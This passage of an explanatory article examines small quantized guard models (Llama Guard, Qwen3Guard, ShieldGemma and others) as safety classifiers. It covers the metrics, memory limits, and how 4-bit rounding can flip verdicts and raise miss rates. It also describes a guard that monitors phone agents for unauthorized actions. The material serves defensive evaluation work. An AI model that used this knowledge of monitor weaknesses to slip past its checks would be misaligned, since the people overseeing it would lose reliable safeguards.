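# Small quantized language models as safety classifiers: accuracy, calibration, ensembles and cascades

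## What is a safety classifier, and why run a small one?

A safety classifier is a model that reads a text and labels it as harmful or not. Chatbot developers use one to check users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both, and their software blocks what the classifier flags. Older safety classifiers were compact text classifiers made for moderating website comments. Since 2023, developers have turned to language models, which they usually fine-tune (train further) on labelled examples. A language model fine-tuned for this task is usually called a guard model.

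Guard models range from 0.6 billion to more than 100 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Models with up to about 4 billion parameters count as small, those with about 7 to 14 billion as mid-sized, and anything above that as large. Quantization shrinks a model further by storing each parameter in fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16), which can make it small enough to run on a phone or home computer. Most privately owned hardware can't hold a much larger model, so it matters in practice whether models this small still classify reliably.

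### Prompts and replies

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later guard models follow. The model receives a numbered list of harm categories with a description of each, then a conversation, then an instruction to judge either the user's message or the assistant's. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct verdict is "safe" for the user's message and "unsafe" for the assistant's reply, which falls under the category of criminal planning.

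Checking the prompt blocks harmful requests before the chatbot replies. Checking the reply lets the chatbot try to respond safely to a harmful request, so users lose only the replies that are harmful. *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, project-free-llama's copy of Meta's model card, reports that filtering prompts reduced violations more than filtering replies in Meta's internal tests, but also increased refusals more.

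Guard models differ in the categories they use. The original Llama Guard had six: violence and hate, sexual content, criminal planning, illegal weapons, controlled substances, and self-harm. Llama Guard 4 has fourteen, including defamation, elections and the abuse of code interpreters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, has nine, including copyright and politically sensitive topics, and adds a middle label, "controversial", for texts whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. The report's results for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard model, show why this label is useful. WildGuard agreed well with the labels of one public test set but flagged far too many texts in another, whose annotators had followed a more permissive policy. Some measured errors are therefore disagreements about policy, which a larger model will not remove.

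### How a language model gives a verdict

Most guard models generate their verdict as text. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary on how likely it is to come next. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to begin its answer with "safe" or "unsafe" and, if "unsafe", to add a line naming the violated categories. The instruction lists the categories, so a developer can edit them. To train the model to follow the list, the team removed random categories during training and relabeled an example "safe" if they had removed every category it violated. Google's guard model ShieldGemma answers a narrower yes-or-no question, whether a text breaks one given rule. It runs once per rule, and the highest resulting probability is the overall score.

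A classification head lets a language model classify text without writing out a verdict. The model's last layer turns the text processed so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, which the model would normally use to compute scores for its whole vocabulary. The head is a small extra layer that maps this vector to the possible labels instead. The "Stream" version of Qwen3Guard has one head for prompts and another for replies. The reply head produces a verdict after every token, so software can cut an answer off while the chatbot is still writing it. Acting on a single token's verdict would stop many harmless replies, so the system flags a reply only when two tokens in a row are labelled unsafe or controversial.

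A developer can use a general model as a safety classifier without training it, by describing the policy in a prompt and asking for a verdict. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tests general models in this role, from a 3-billion-parameter model by Cohere to a 235-billion-parameter model by Alibaba, alongside three fine-tuned guards. The method depends on the model answering in the requested format. When Inan and colleagues gave their task to Llama 2 7B without fine-tuning, it returned only malformed answers.

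OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard combines these approaches. OpenAI fine-tuned it for labelling, but the developer supplies the policy at run time, and the model writes out its reasoning before reaching a conclusion. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents this as a way to change a policy without retraining that takes more time and computation.

### From two scores to a probability

A written verdict looks like a bare yes or no, but the scores behind it hold more. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the scores of the two verdict words, ignore the rest of the vocabulary, and rescale:

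p(harmful) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

Here z_unsafe and z_safe are the raw scores the model gives the two words when it is about to output its verdict. Suppose they are 2.0 and 1.0. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(1.0) is 2.72, and the harm probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Adding 5 to both scores would not change the probability, which depends only on the difference between them, called the margin. A margin of 1 gives 0.73, a margin of 0.1 gives 0.52, and a margin of zero gives exactly 0.5.

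*ShieldGemma* (2024) uses the same formula for its "Yes" and "No", with two optional settings that pull the result towards 0.5. The formula suits a model that reasons at length before its verdict less well, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict by the time the model writes it.

A developer picks a threshold, and the classifier flags every item that scores above it. The example, at 0.73, would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses. Developers can also set a separate threshold for each category, such as a stricter one for weapons than for profanity. Qwen3Guard offers a coarser control, a middle label that developers can count as harmful ("strict" mode) or harmless ("loose" mode). The probability is a score from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.73 doesn't necessarily mean that 73 out of 100 such items are harmful.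 Developers need to test separately how well the scores match the actual rate of harm.

### Counting the errors

Take 200 texts, of which 100 are harmful, and a classifier that produces these verdicts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier failed to flag, here 20 of 100, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful items it caught, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, which most papers call the false positive rate, is the share of harmless items it flagged, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of flags that were correct, here 80 of 90, or 89%.

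F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 / (0.89 + 0.80) = 0.84. Papers on guard models report it more often than any other metric, but it doesn't show how a classifier's errors divide between missed harmful texts and flagged harmless ones. A second classifier that misses only 10 of the harmful texts but flags 24 of the harmless ones also has an F1 of 0.84. It would be better for a service where a single dangerous answer is a serious problem, but clearly worse for a homework helper that must not keep blocking history questions. F1 also leaves out the 90 harmless texts that the first classifier correctly passed.

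Some papers, such as Inan et al., avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds. AUPRC is a fair way to compare rankings, but anyone who deploys a classifier has to choose one threshold and accept the resulting errors.

### What fits in memory

To find how many bytes of memory a model's weights need, multiply the number of parameters by the bits per parameter and divide by 8. Eight billion parameters need 16 GB at 16 bits each and 4 GB at 4 bits. One billion need 2 GB and 0.5 GB. Published figures can look slightly lower. For example, *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) lists the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 at 14.9 GB, which matches 16 billion bytes counted in binary gigabytes.

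Running a quantized model takes more memory than the rounded weights alone. The software needs working memory that grows with the length of the text, the model files include extra numbers for converting the rounded weights back, and some layers often stay at higher precision. For example, Fedorov and colleagues made a guard model for phones by cutting a Llama model down to 1.12 billion parameters and reducing most of its layers to 4 bits. The model still took up 0.9 GB because the table that turns tokens into vectors remained at 16 bits. Rounding that table as well reduced the model to 0.5 GB. They then removed nearly all of the output layer, since a guard model uses only 20 of the roughly 128,000 tokens it could produce, which reduced the size to 440 MB.

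That file ran on a Motorola Razr's CPU at 30 or more tokens per second. The first token took up to 2.5 seconds, and this delay matters more than the speed for a classifier that gives its verdict in the first token. Phones have little spare memory, and the operating system may slow down or interfere with an app that uses a lot of it. A 4-bit model with 1 billion parameters fits comfortably, and one with 4 billion, which takes 2 GB, is plausible on a recent phone with plenty of memory.

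A laptop with 16 GB of memory can hold an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits alongside its other programs, although each verdict may take seconds without a graphics processor. A graphics card with 8 GB can hold the same model with some room left for working memory, and can barely fit a 12-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (6 GB). A 12 GB card can hold a 4-billion-parameter model at the full 16 bits or an 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits. Neither card can hold the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model, which needs 16 GB according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* model card. On a home computer, the classifier often has to share the graphics card with the chatbot it monitors.

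### Reasons to run one locally

The clearest reason to run a small classifier is privacy. A classifier on the device can check a medical question or a private diary without sending it to anyone. It also works without a connection, whereas an app that relies on a remote classifier must either block everything or let everything through unchecked when the network fails.

Delay and cost both favor a small classifier, since it has to run on every message, including the great majority that are harmless. OpenAI reports that in some recent launches its reasoning-based safety checks took up to 16% of total computation. To limit this, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look. Companies also choose small models for their own servers. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard with a 1.7-billion-parameter base model that the security company Sangfor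 put into production in March 2026.

Small models are not always fast enough. Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, report that current open guards take seconds per request on an ordinary processor. They trained much smaller classifiers to imitate the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3. The one built on an encoder, a type of model that reads text but doesn't generate it, took about 24 milliseconds. Small models also hold less knowledge. Fedorov and colleagues warn that judging defamation, intellectual property or election claims can require up-to-date facts, and they advise developers to use the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 where they can.

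### The open models and the test sets

Much of the published evidence concerns five families of guard models with downloadable weights. The last column shows the memory formula's result for each nominal size, so real files will be somewhat larger.

| Family | Developer | Parameters | Latest text model | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta | 1B and 8B (version 3), 12B (version 4) | 2025 | 0.5, 4 and 6 GB |
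| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | 2025 | 0.3, 2 and 4 GB |
| Granite Guardian | IBM | 2B, 5B, 8B | April 2026 (8B) | 1, 2.5 and 4 GB |
| ShieldGemma | Google | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2024 | 1, 4.5 and 13.5 GB |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 21B, 117B | October 2025 | 10.5 and 58.5 GB |

The Granite Guardian sizes come from LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* model card, the gpt-oss-safeguard models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model. They therefore run faster than their size suggests, but they still need enough memory to hold all their parameters.

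Developers keep releasing new small guards. In August 2026, the French company Mistral released a 3-billion-parameter guard for text and images, which accepts policies written in plain language, according to *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Older model families are still the usual baselines. For example, *UniGuard* (2026), an October paper, compares a 0.6-billion-parameter guard with Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3.

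Researchers score these models on a handful of public test sets, and six of them recur:

- WildGuardMix holds prompts and replies, both plain and adversarial, with a large training part and a separate test part that many papers call WildGuardTest.
- ToxicChat holds about 10,000 messages from real users of an open-source chatbot, with labels for toxicity.
- XSTest is built around harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about killing a computer process, and so exposes false alarms.
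- BeaverTails pairs prompts with chatbot replies, and researchers use it to test verdicts on replies.
- OpenAI Moderation is a set of 1,680 texts from the web, with labels in eight categories; they read little like messages to a chatbot.
- HarmBench collects harmful requests, some versions of it with jailbreaks (wording designed to slip past safeguards) and some with the replies that chatbots gave.

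A test set can measure false alarms only if it includes harmless items. The plain HarmBench prompts are all harmful, so every flag on them is correct, and a high F1 on this set shows only that the classifier catches blatant requests.

At 4 bits per parameter, three classifiers with 4 billion parameters each take up 6 GB of memory, the same as one classifier with 12 billion. Someone with an 8 GB card could install either, or could run one small classifier and leave the rest of the memory for the chatbot. The question is whether one small model, several small models or one larger model gives the most reliable classifications.

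## What does quantization do to a safety classifier?

A classifier mostly still works when its parameters take up only 4 bits each, as the memory figures above assume. In large tests of models that choose among fixed options, 8-bit versions changed about 1 to 2% of decisions and 4-bit versions about 3 to 6%, and accuracy often barely changed. The changed decisions are mostly close calls. However, some of a safety classifier's close calls concern dangerous texts, so it can miss more of these even when its overall accuracy stays the same.

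### Rounding four weights

A model's parameters are mostly weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so quantization software has to move every weight to one of 16 levels. The simplest method stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, together with a scale that turns the whole numbers back into weights. Take the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.03. Dividing the largest by 7 gives a scale of 0.1:

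| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored number | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Rounding has changed no weight by more than 0.05, which is half the scale, but it has reduced the smallest weight to zero. The effect on the weighted sum depends on the inputs. With inputs of 1, 2, 1 and 3, the sum is 0.25 before rounding and 0.20 after it. A language model computes a vast number of such sums for every token, and many of the errors cancel. The remaining errors affect the scores for "safe" and "unsafe".

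Eight bits allow 256 levels, and the same weights would be rounded to 0.70, −0.331, 0.121 and 0.028. Three bits allow only eight levels, so the weights would be rounded to 0.70, −0.23, 0.23 and 0, and the third would nearly double.

One unusually large weight, an outlier, makes the scale too coarse for the others. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would round to zero. Quantization software therefore splits the weights into groups, each with its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Smaller groups reduce the error but take more space. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, while one for every 256 adds a sixteenth of a bit.

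Some methods also round the activations, the intermediate results that pass from one layer of the model to the next. This speeds up the arithmetic on suitable chips but adds a second source of error.

### Rounding during or after training

Post-training quantization rounds a finished model without training it further. Four kinds come up repeatedly in the evidence:

- NF4 spaces its 16 levels unevenly, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie.
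- GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts those it has not yet rounded, so that the layer's output on a set of sample texts changes as little as possible.
- AWQ uses sample texts to find the weights that multiply the largest inputs, and rescales them so that rounding harms them less.
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on home computers. Its Q8_0 and Q4_0 variants use plain rounding in small groups, at 8 and 4 bits. Q4_K_M gives some parts of the model more than 4 bits.

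The extra bits make the file larger. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) lists a 9-billion-parameter model at 18.16 GB in 16 bits, 9.66 GB as Q8_0 and 5.72 GB as Q4_K_M. The Q4_K_M file works out at about 5 bits per parameter.

The same quantization method can degrade a small model more than a larger one. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (2026) reports changes in perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, perplexity rose by 0.1% with Q8_0, 4.7% with Q4_K_M and 12.3% with AWQ. With AWQ, the increase was 2.2% at 3 billion parameters and 0.2% at 7 billion. On a second set of texts, the AWQ increase fell from 9.4% at 1 billion parameters to 2.1% at 3 billion, then rose to 4.4% at 7 billion.

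Quantization-aware training fine-tunes a model while its weights are being rounded. For each training example, the model computes its answer with rounded weights, and the training software then adjusts the unrounded originals. A tiny change to an original weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so it doesn't show which direction would improve the answer. The software therefore usually calculates the adjustment as if any change to an original weight changed its rounded value by the same amount. Over many examples, the weights move to values at which rounding does less harm. The method needs training data and far more computation than GPTQ or NF4.

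### When a verdict flips

Write d for the difference between the two verdict scores, z_unsafe − z_safe. Rounding changes the two scores by some amounts e_unsafe and e_safe, so the new difference is:

d′ = d + (e_unsafe − e_safe)

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags a text when the difference is positive. The verdict flips only if quantization moves the difference towards zero by more than the margin. For example, if the difference is 0.3, the harm probability is 0.57. A change of −0.5 lowers the difference to −0.2 and the probability to 0.45, so the classifier passes a text that it used to flag. If the difference is 4, the same change lowers it to 3.5, and the probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. If rounding raises or lowers both scores equally, the difference and the probability stay the same.

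The threshold determines which texts a small change can reclassify. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A change of −0.5 would then move a text with a difference of 1.6 (probability 0.83) to 1.1 (0.75), below the threshold. The text with a difference of 0.3 would pass both before and after the change.

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, prove a related guarantee: the top answer stays the same if every score moves by less than half the margin. However, it is hard to know how far the scores can move. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026), which covers accept-or-reject decisions by eleven models, calculates a worst-case limit, but it is far too loose to guarantee that any useful share of the verdicts would stay the same.

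The change in the score difference is better described statistically. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats it as normally distributed noise in reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which score chatbot replies so that developers can train on the preferred ones. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 50% at a margin of zero, 16% at one σ and about 2% at two. Across 30 combinations of model and rounding method, 88.9% to 100% of flips occurred at margins below two σ.

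In *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, Kiselev (2026) found the same pattern in a small image classifier. Rounding its weights to 6 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points but changed 5.3% of its decisions, including 24.5% of the close calls.

Rounding might also shift the differences in a consistent direction. If it lowers the difference by the same amount for every text, a developer can undo the shift by moving the threshold. Noise that raises the difference for some texts and lowers it for others is harder to correct, because no single threshold can restore the original verdicts.

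### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

Quantization can change a classifier's individual verdicts with little effect on its accuracy. Suppose a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 texts right, and quantization flips 2% of the right verdicts and 10% of the wrong ones. That makes 17 new errors and 15 corrections, so the two versions disagree on 32 texts, but accuracy falls only from 85.0% to 84.8%. Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found a similar pattern in language models answering multiple-choice questions. Right answers change much less often than wrong ones because they tend to have larger margins. But there are more right answers to begin with, so the number of new errors roughly equals the number of corrections.

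The cancellation can hide a change in the kinds of errors a safety classifier makes. The classifier in the earlier example flagged 80 of 100 harmful texts and 10 of 100 harmless ones. If rounding lowers its harm scores slightly, it might pass five more harmful texts and five more harmless ones. It would still classify 170 of the 200 texts correctly, but its miss rate would rise from 20% to 25% and its false-alarm rate would fall from 10% to 5%.

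Blagojevich and Sunderland give the most careful count of flips. They tested two models that the company Cloudflare built to choose among fixed options, one mid-sized and one large, on 2,400 decisions such as recognizing a customer's intent or checking whether one sentence follows from another. They compared each quantized version with a 16-bit version running in the same software:

| Format | Bits | Flips, 9B model | Flips, 27B model |
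|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 0.88% | 1.04% |
| FP8, activations also rounded | 8 | 2.12% | 1.62% |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 5.79% | 3.50% |
| NVFP4, activations also rounded | 4 | 5.79% | 5.67% |

On a larger set of 31,275 questions, the Q4_K_M version of the 27-billion-parameter model got only six fewer right than the original, but 436 answers changed from right to wrong and 430 from wrong to right. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the net change was 114 questions, but 527 answers changed from right to wrong.

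Some flips are not caused by quantization. Blagojevich and Sunderland found that restarting the server, switching to other software or processing more texts at once changed up to 0.92% of decisions at the same precision. Every 4-bit effect was clearly larger than this, but a few of the 8-bit effects were not. If a 16-bit model is run in one program and an 8-bit model in another, the difference between their results may be due to the program as much as the rounding.

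Small models are about as accurate at 8 bits as at 16. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared Q8_0 versions of models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters with their 16-bit originals on 307,900 decisions, and they agreed on 98.9%, 99.0% and 99.2% of them. Accuracy changed by at most 0.018 percentage points. But the probability of an individual decision changed by as much as 0.17 to 0.28, depending on the model. Agreement was lowest, around 97%, on questions that asked for a score on a scale, where neighboring levels often have similar probabilities. This is a reason to be cautious about quantizing guards that sort texts into safe, controversial and unsafe.

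Flips can be much more common where models are unsure. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized models on questions that probe for social bias. In the most extreme cases, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same.

### What happens to confidence

Quantization can change a classifier's probabilities without changing its verdict. A model that gave two options 0.51 and 0.49 might give them 0.95 and 0.05 after quantization. It still picks the same option, but a close call now looks like a clear case. This matters to any system that uses the probability, for instance to set a stricter threshold for weapons or to pick out texts for a second check.

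Yang and colleagues measured such changes in eight general language models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, rounded to 4 bits, on nine question-answering test sets. The NF4 quantization method lowered accuracy in 85% of the 72 combinations of model and test set. It worsened expected calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, in 67%. Average confidence changed by 0.019 with NF4 and by 0.058 with GPTQ, another quantization method, when GPTQ used sample texts from Wikipedia. The gap between the two most probable answers changed by 0.14 with NF4 and by 0.19 with GPTQ. On several test sets, the quantized models became less confident when they were right but stayed about as confident when they were wrong, which makes confidence scores less useful for spotting errors.

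The task in this study closest to a safety verdict was a two-way choice about whether a passage contains the answer to a question. After GPTQ quantization with Wikipedia samples, the models agreed with their full-precision versions on only 74% of items. Agreement rose to 85% when three quarters of the samples were close calls for the full-precision model and one quarter was generic text. Samples made up only of close calls did worse, at 81%, and on ordinary multiple-choice questions the three-quarters mixture was no better than simpler choices. For a guard model, this suggests giving GPTQ a good share of borderline prompts and replies instead of encyclopedia articles.

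Llama-3.2-1B accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Without it, average agreement under the best mixture was 94%. The two averages together imply that it agreed with its unquantized original on only about a quarter of the items, so most of its answers switched on this two-way choice. Temperature scaling could not repair this, because it never changes which answer has the higher score. Meta built its smallest guards from this model, but Yang and colleagues had not fine-tuned it for the task, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained guard would fare. It does show that 4-bit rounding can severely alter a single small model's answers even when the average across models looks acceptable.

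### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4

Meta's phone-sized guard from 2024 is now an old model, but its developers documented the compression unusually well. Fedorov and colleagues combined four techniques.

They began by pruning, which means removing parts of the model. They ran training data through Llama 3.2 1B and compared each layer's input with its output. They then removed the 4 of its 16 layers that changed their input least, since these were the least useful. They also narrowed the remaining layers from 8,192 internal units to 6,400 by dropping the units with the weakest average activity.

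The team then fine-tuned the pruned model on moderation data with quantization-aware training. The rounding rule was close to the one in the four-weight example:

Q(w) = s × clip(round(w/s), −8, 7), with s = max|w| / 7.5

Here w is a weight, s is the scale and "clip" limits the result to the range from −8 to 7. Each group of 256 weights had its own scale. Fedorov and colleagues quantized the activations to 8 bits, with a new scale for every token. The table that turns tokens into vectors needed no special training. They rounded it to 4 bits in groups of 32 and found accuracy largely unaffected.

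Cutting the output layer to 20 tokens removed nearly 263 million of its parameters and left about 41,000. The verdicts did not change, because they had never depended on the discarded outputs.

The fourth technique, distillation, trains a small model to reproduce the scores of a larger one, called the teacher, so that it learns from the teacher's certainty as well as its verdicts. Distillation raised F1 by 1.3 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. The paper identifies the teacher as Llama Guard 2-8B in one place and Llama Guard 3-8B in another.

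The finished model took up 440 MB, against 2.8 GB for the uncompressed Llama Guard 3-1B. Meta compared it with its two larger siblings in nine languages. Each cell gives F1, then the false-alarm rate:

| Language | 1B, 4-bit | 1B, 16-bit | 8B, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.904 / 0.084 | 0.899 / 0.090 | 0.939 / 0.040 |
| French | 0.873 / 0.072 | 0.939 / 0.012 | 0.943 / 0.036 |
| German | 0.847 / 0.135 | 0.851 / 0.060 | 0.877 / 0.032 |
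| Italian | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.897 / 0.111 | 0.873 / 0.038 |
| Spanish | 0.855 / 0.084 | 0.840 / 0.084 | 0.875 / 0.023 |
| Portuguese | 0.844 / 0.112 | 0.798 / 0.108 | 0.860 / 0.060 |
| Hindi | 0.782 / 0.104 | 0.815 / 0.088 | 0.871 / 0.050 |
| Vietnamese | 0.825 / 0.130 | 0.819 / 0.099 | 0.890 / 0.034 |
| Indonesian | 0.833 / 0.121 | 0.875 / 0.083 | 0.915 / 0.048 |

In English, the compressed model had a slightly higher F1 and a slightly lower false-alarm rate than the 16-bit model of the same family. Fedorov and colleagues write that it matched or beat the 16-bit model's F1 in five of the eight other languages, but the published figures show this in only four: Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Its false-alarm rate was the same as the 16-bit model's in Italian and Spanish and higher in the other six. In German the rate rose from 0.060 to 0.135, so the compressed model wrongly flagged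 more than twice as many harmless texts, while F1 fell by only 0.004. In French the rate rose sixfold. The Italian results for the two 1B models are identical to three decimal places, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

These figures don't isolate the effect of quantization, because the compressed model also differs from the 16-bit one in its number of layers and its training. Distillation alone added 1.3 points, more than the compressed model's 0.5-point advantage in English, so rounding and pruning may well have caused a loss that distillation then made up. Meta also used an internal test set and reported neither its size nor any margins of error, so outsiders can't tell which of the smaller differences are real. The gap to the 8-billion-parameter guard is easier to interpret, because the larger model raised fewer false alarms in every language, often half as many or fewer.

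### Other guards before and after quantization

Wang and Li (2025), in *OpenGuardrails*, fine-tuned a much larger model, with 14 billion parameters, as a guard and compressed it with GPTQ. They report that it kept over 98% of its benchmark accuracy and describe it as having 3.3 billion parameters. Quantization doesn't remove parameters, so that number is probably a measure of size. At 4 bits, 14 billion parameters take up 7 GB, about as much as 3.5 billion do at 16 bits. A file of that size would not fit comfortably on most phones.

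The compressed guard averaged an F1 of 87.1 on six English prompt test sets. If it had kept exactly 98% of the original's F1, the original would have scored 88.9. A loss of up to 1.8 points might be acceptable, but the 98% figure doesn't show whether it came from misses or false alarms, or how many verdicts changed in total. The number of changed verdicts will also depend on the threshold for the harm probability, because each threshold has different texts close to it. Wang and Li let administrators choose 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

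*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) compares a more recent guard at three precisions. The guard is a 2-billion-parameter model that monitors AI agents operating a phone. It checks the screen and the agent's next action, such as confirming a payment, and blocks the action if the user hasn't authorized it. The guard comes in two versions, one that writes a long explanation before its verdict and one that writes a short one. The test set holds 210 recorded sequences with violations and 210 harmless counterparts. The miss rate below is the share of violations that the guard allowed, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless sequences that it interrupted at least once.

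| Precision | Long: misses | Long: false alarms | Short: misses | Short: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 19.0% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 18.1% |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 18.3% | 11.0% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| 4-bit (Q4_0) | 22.1% | 10.5% | 19.0% | 14.3% |

The 4-bit versions missed somewhat more violations and raised fewer false alarms, as one would expect if rounding had lowered the harm scores slightly. Looking only at the measure Zhang and colleagues emphasize, quantization appears to do almost no harm. The share of violations that the guard both judged unsafe and blocked fell by at most 1.4 points.

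The pattern is tentative for two reasons. First, the numbers are small, with the long version missing only about 9 more of the 290 violations. Second, precision was not the only change, because the 16-bit guard ran on a workstation graphics card in one program, while the quantized ones ran on a phone chip in another. This guard also writes text before it decides, so one changed word early on could change its verdict, which the simple flip condition does not capture.

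Going from 8 to 4 bits brought modest savings on the phone. For the long version, the median time per decision fell from 7.7 to 5.9 seconds, but peak memory only fell from 3.80 to 3.69 GiB. A developer might reasonably prefer 8 bits if the extra delay is tolerable.

### Uneven losses on clinical tests

Medical models are a useful comparison because hospitals also want models that run on local hardware and make few dangerous mistakes. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (Twagirayezu and Mitra, 2026) tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at 16, 8 and 4 bits, using GPTQ. At 8 bits, no multiple-choice score fell by more than 1.9% of its original value. At 4 bits, the losses varied more between models. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, one model lost nothing and BioMistral-7B lost 19.7%.

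That headline loss is weaker evidence than it seems. BioMistral's score fell from 0.213 to 0.171, but random guessing among four options would earn 0.25, so there was no evidence that it had knowledge to lose. The study's largest loss on emergency cases, 26.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, is based on only 19 items, and the model graded its own answers.

The results on harmful requests are more relevant to safety classifiers than the exam results. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B kept nearly all of its accuracy on both medical exams, but its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30 fewer refusals out of 450 requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more. These numbers don't directly measure how quantization affects a classifier, because refusing a request is a different task from labelling it and the test used a keyword search to identify refusals. Still, a quantized model's results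 on general knowledge tests seem to be a poor guide to its behavior on harmful texts.

The choice of sample texts for GPTQ had even larger effects than the number of bits. Twagirayezu and Mitra replaced the Wikipedia samples with questions from MedQA, a US medical exam, hoping to preserve medical knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B's MedQA score then fell from 0.531 to 0.269, close to guessing. Med42-8B's MedQA score also collapsed, but its MedMCQA score more than doubled, from 0.260 to 0.561. Swings this large may reflect how the models format or choose their answers more than what they know. Samples from the right field evidently don't guarantee a good result, so a developer who follows Yang and colleagues' approach should still test the finished guard.

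### The paired test that guard models need

MobileGrail covers 8 and 4 bits but not 3, and its comparison changes the software and hardware along with the precision. A cleaner test would run one trained guard at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits on the same texts, with the same instructions, program and machine. It would record both verdict scores every time, so researchers could measure how margins change and count flipped verdicts at any threshold. A repeat run after a restart, with nothing else changed, would show how many verdicts flip without quantization.

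The important results would be the flips, sorted by direction and by the true label:

| Change after quantization | Harmful text | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before, passed now | New miss | False alarm removed |
| Passed before, flagged now | Miss removed | New false alarm |

Comparing the 16-bit and 4-bit verdicts on each sequence lets us judge whether a change is more than chance. In the MobileGrail test, the long version interrupted 30 harmless sequences at 16 bits and 22 at 4 bits. If only eight verdicts changed, all in the same direction, chance alone would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If 15 changed one way and 7 the other, the totals would be the same, but chance would produce a split that uneven about 13% of the time. The published rates don't distinguish between these cases.

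The test would also need enough texts. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula to quantization. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the smallest detectable change in accuracy is at most:

2.8 × √(ρ/m)

Here ρ is the share of texts on which the two versions disagree, and m is the number of texts. If the versions disagree on 5%, 1,000 texts are enough to detect a change of 2 percentage points. Detecting 1 point takes about 3,900 texts, and half a point takes nearly 15,700. To measure misses and false alarms separately, researchers would need that many harmful texts and that many harmless ones. They would also need both sets in each language, because Meta's compressed guard held steady in English while its false alarms in German more than doubled.

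## How do small classifiers compare with larger ones?

A larger guard model usually beats a smaller version of the same guard, but the gap ranges from zero to 25 F1 points. A well-trained guard with 0.6 billion parameters can even beat another developer's guard with 12 billion. Small guards do best on texts that resemble their training data and worst on requests whose meaning is disguised, or on formats or policies that their training did not cover.

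F1 scores in this section are out of 100. Most of the papers don't report quantizing the classifiers they compared, so any loss from 4-bit rounding would add to the gaps described here.

### The same guard at several sizes

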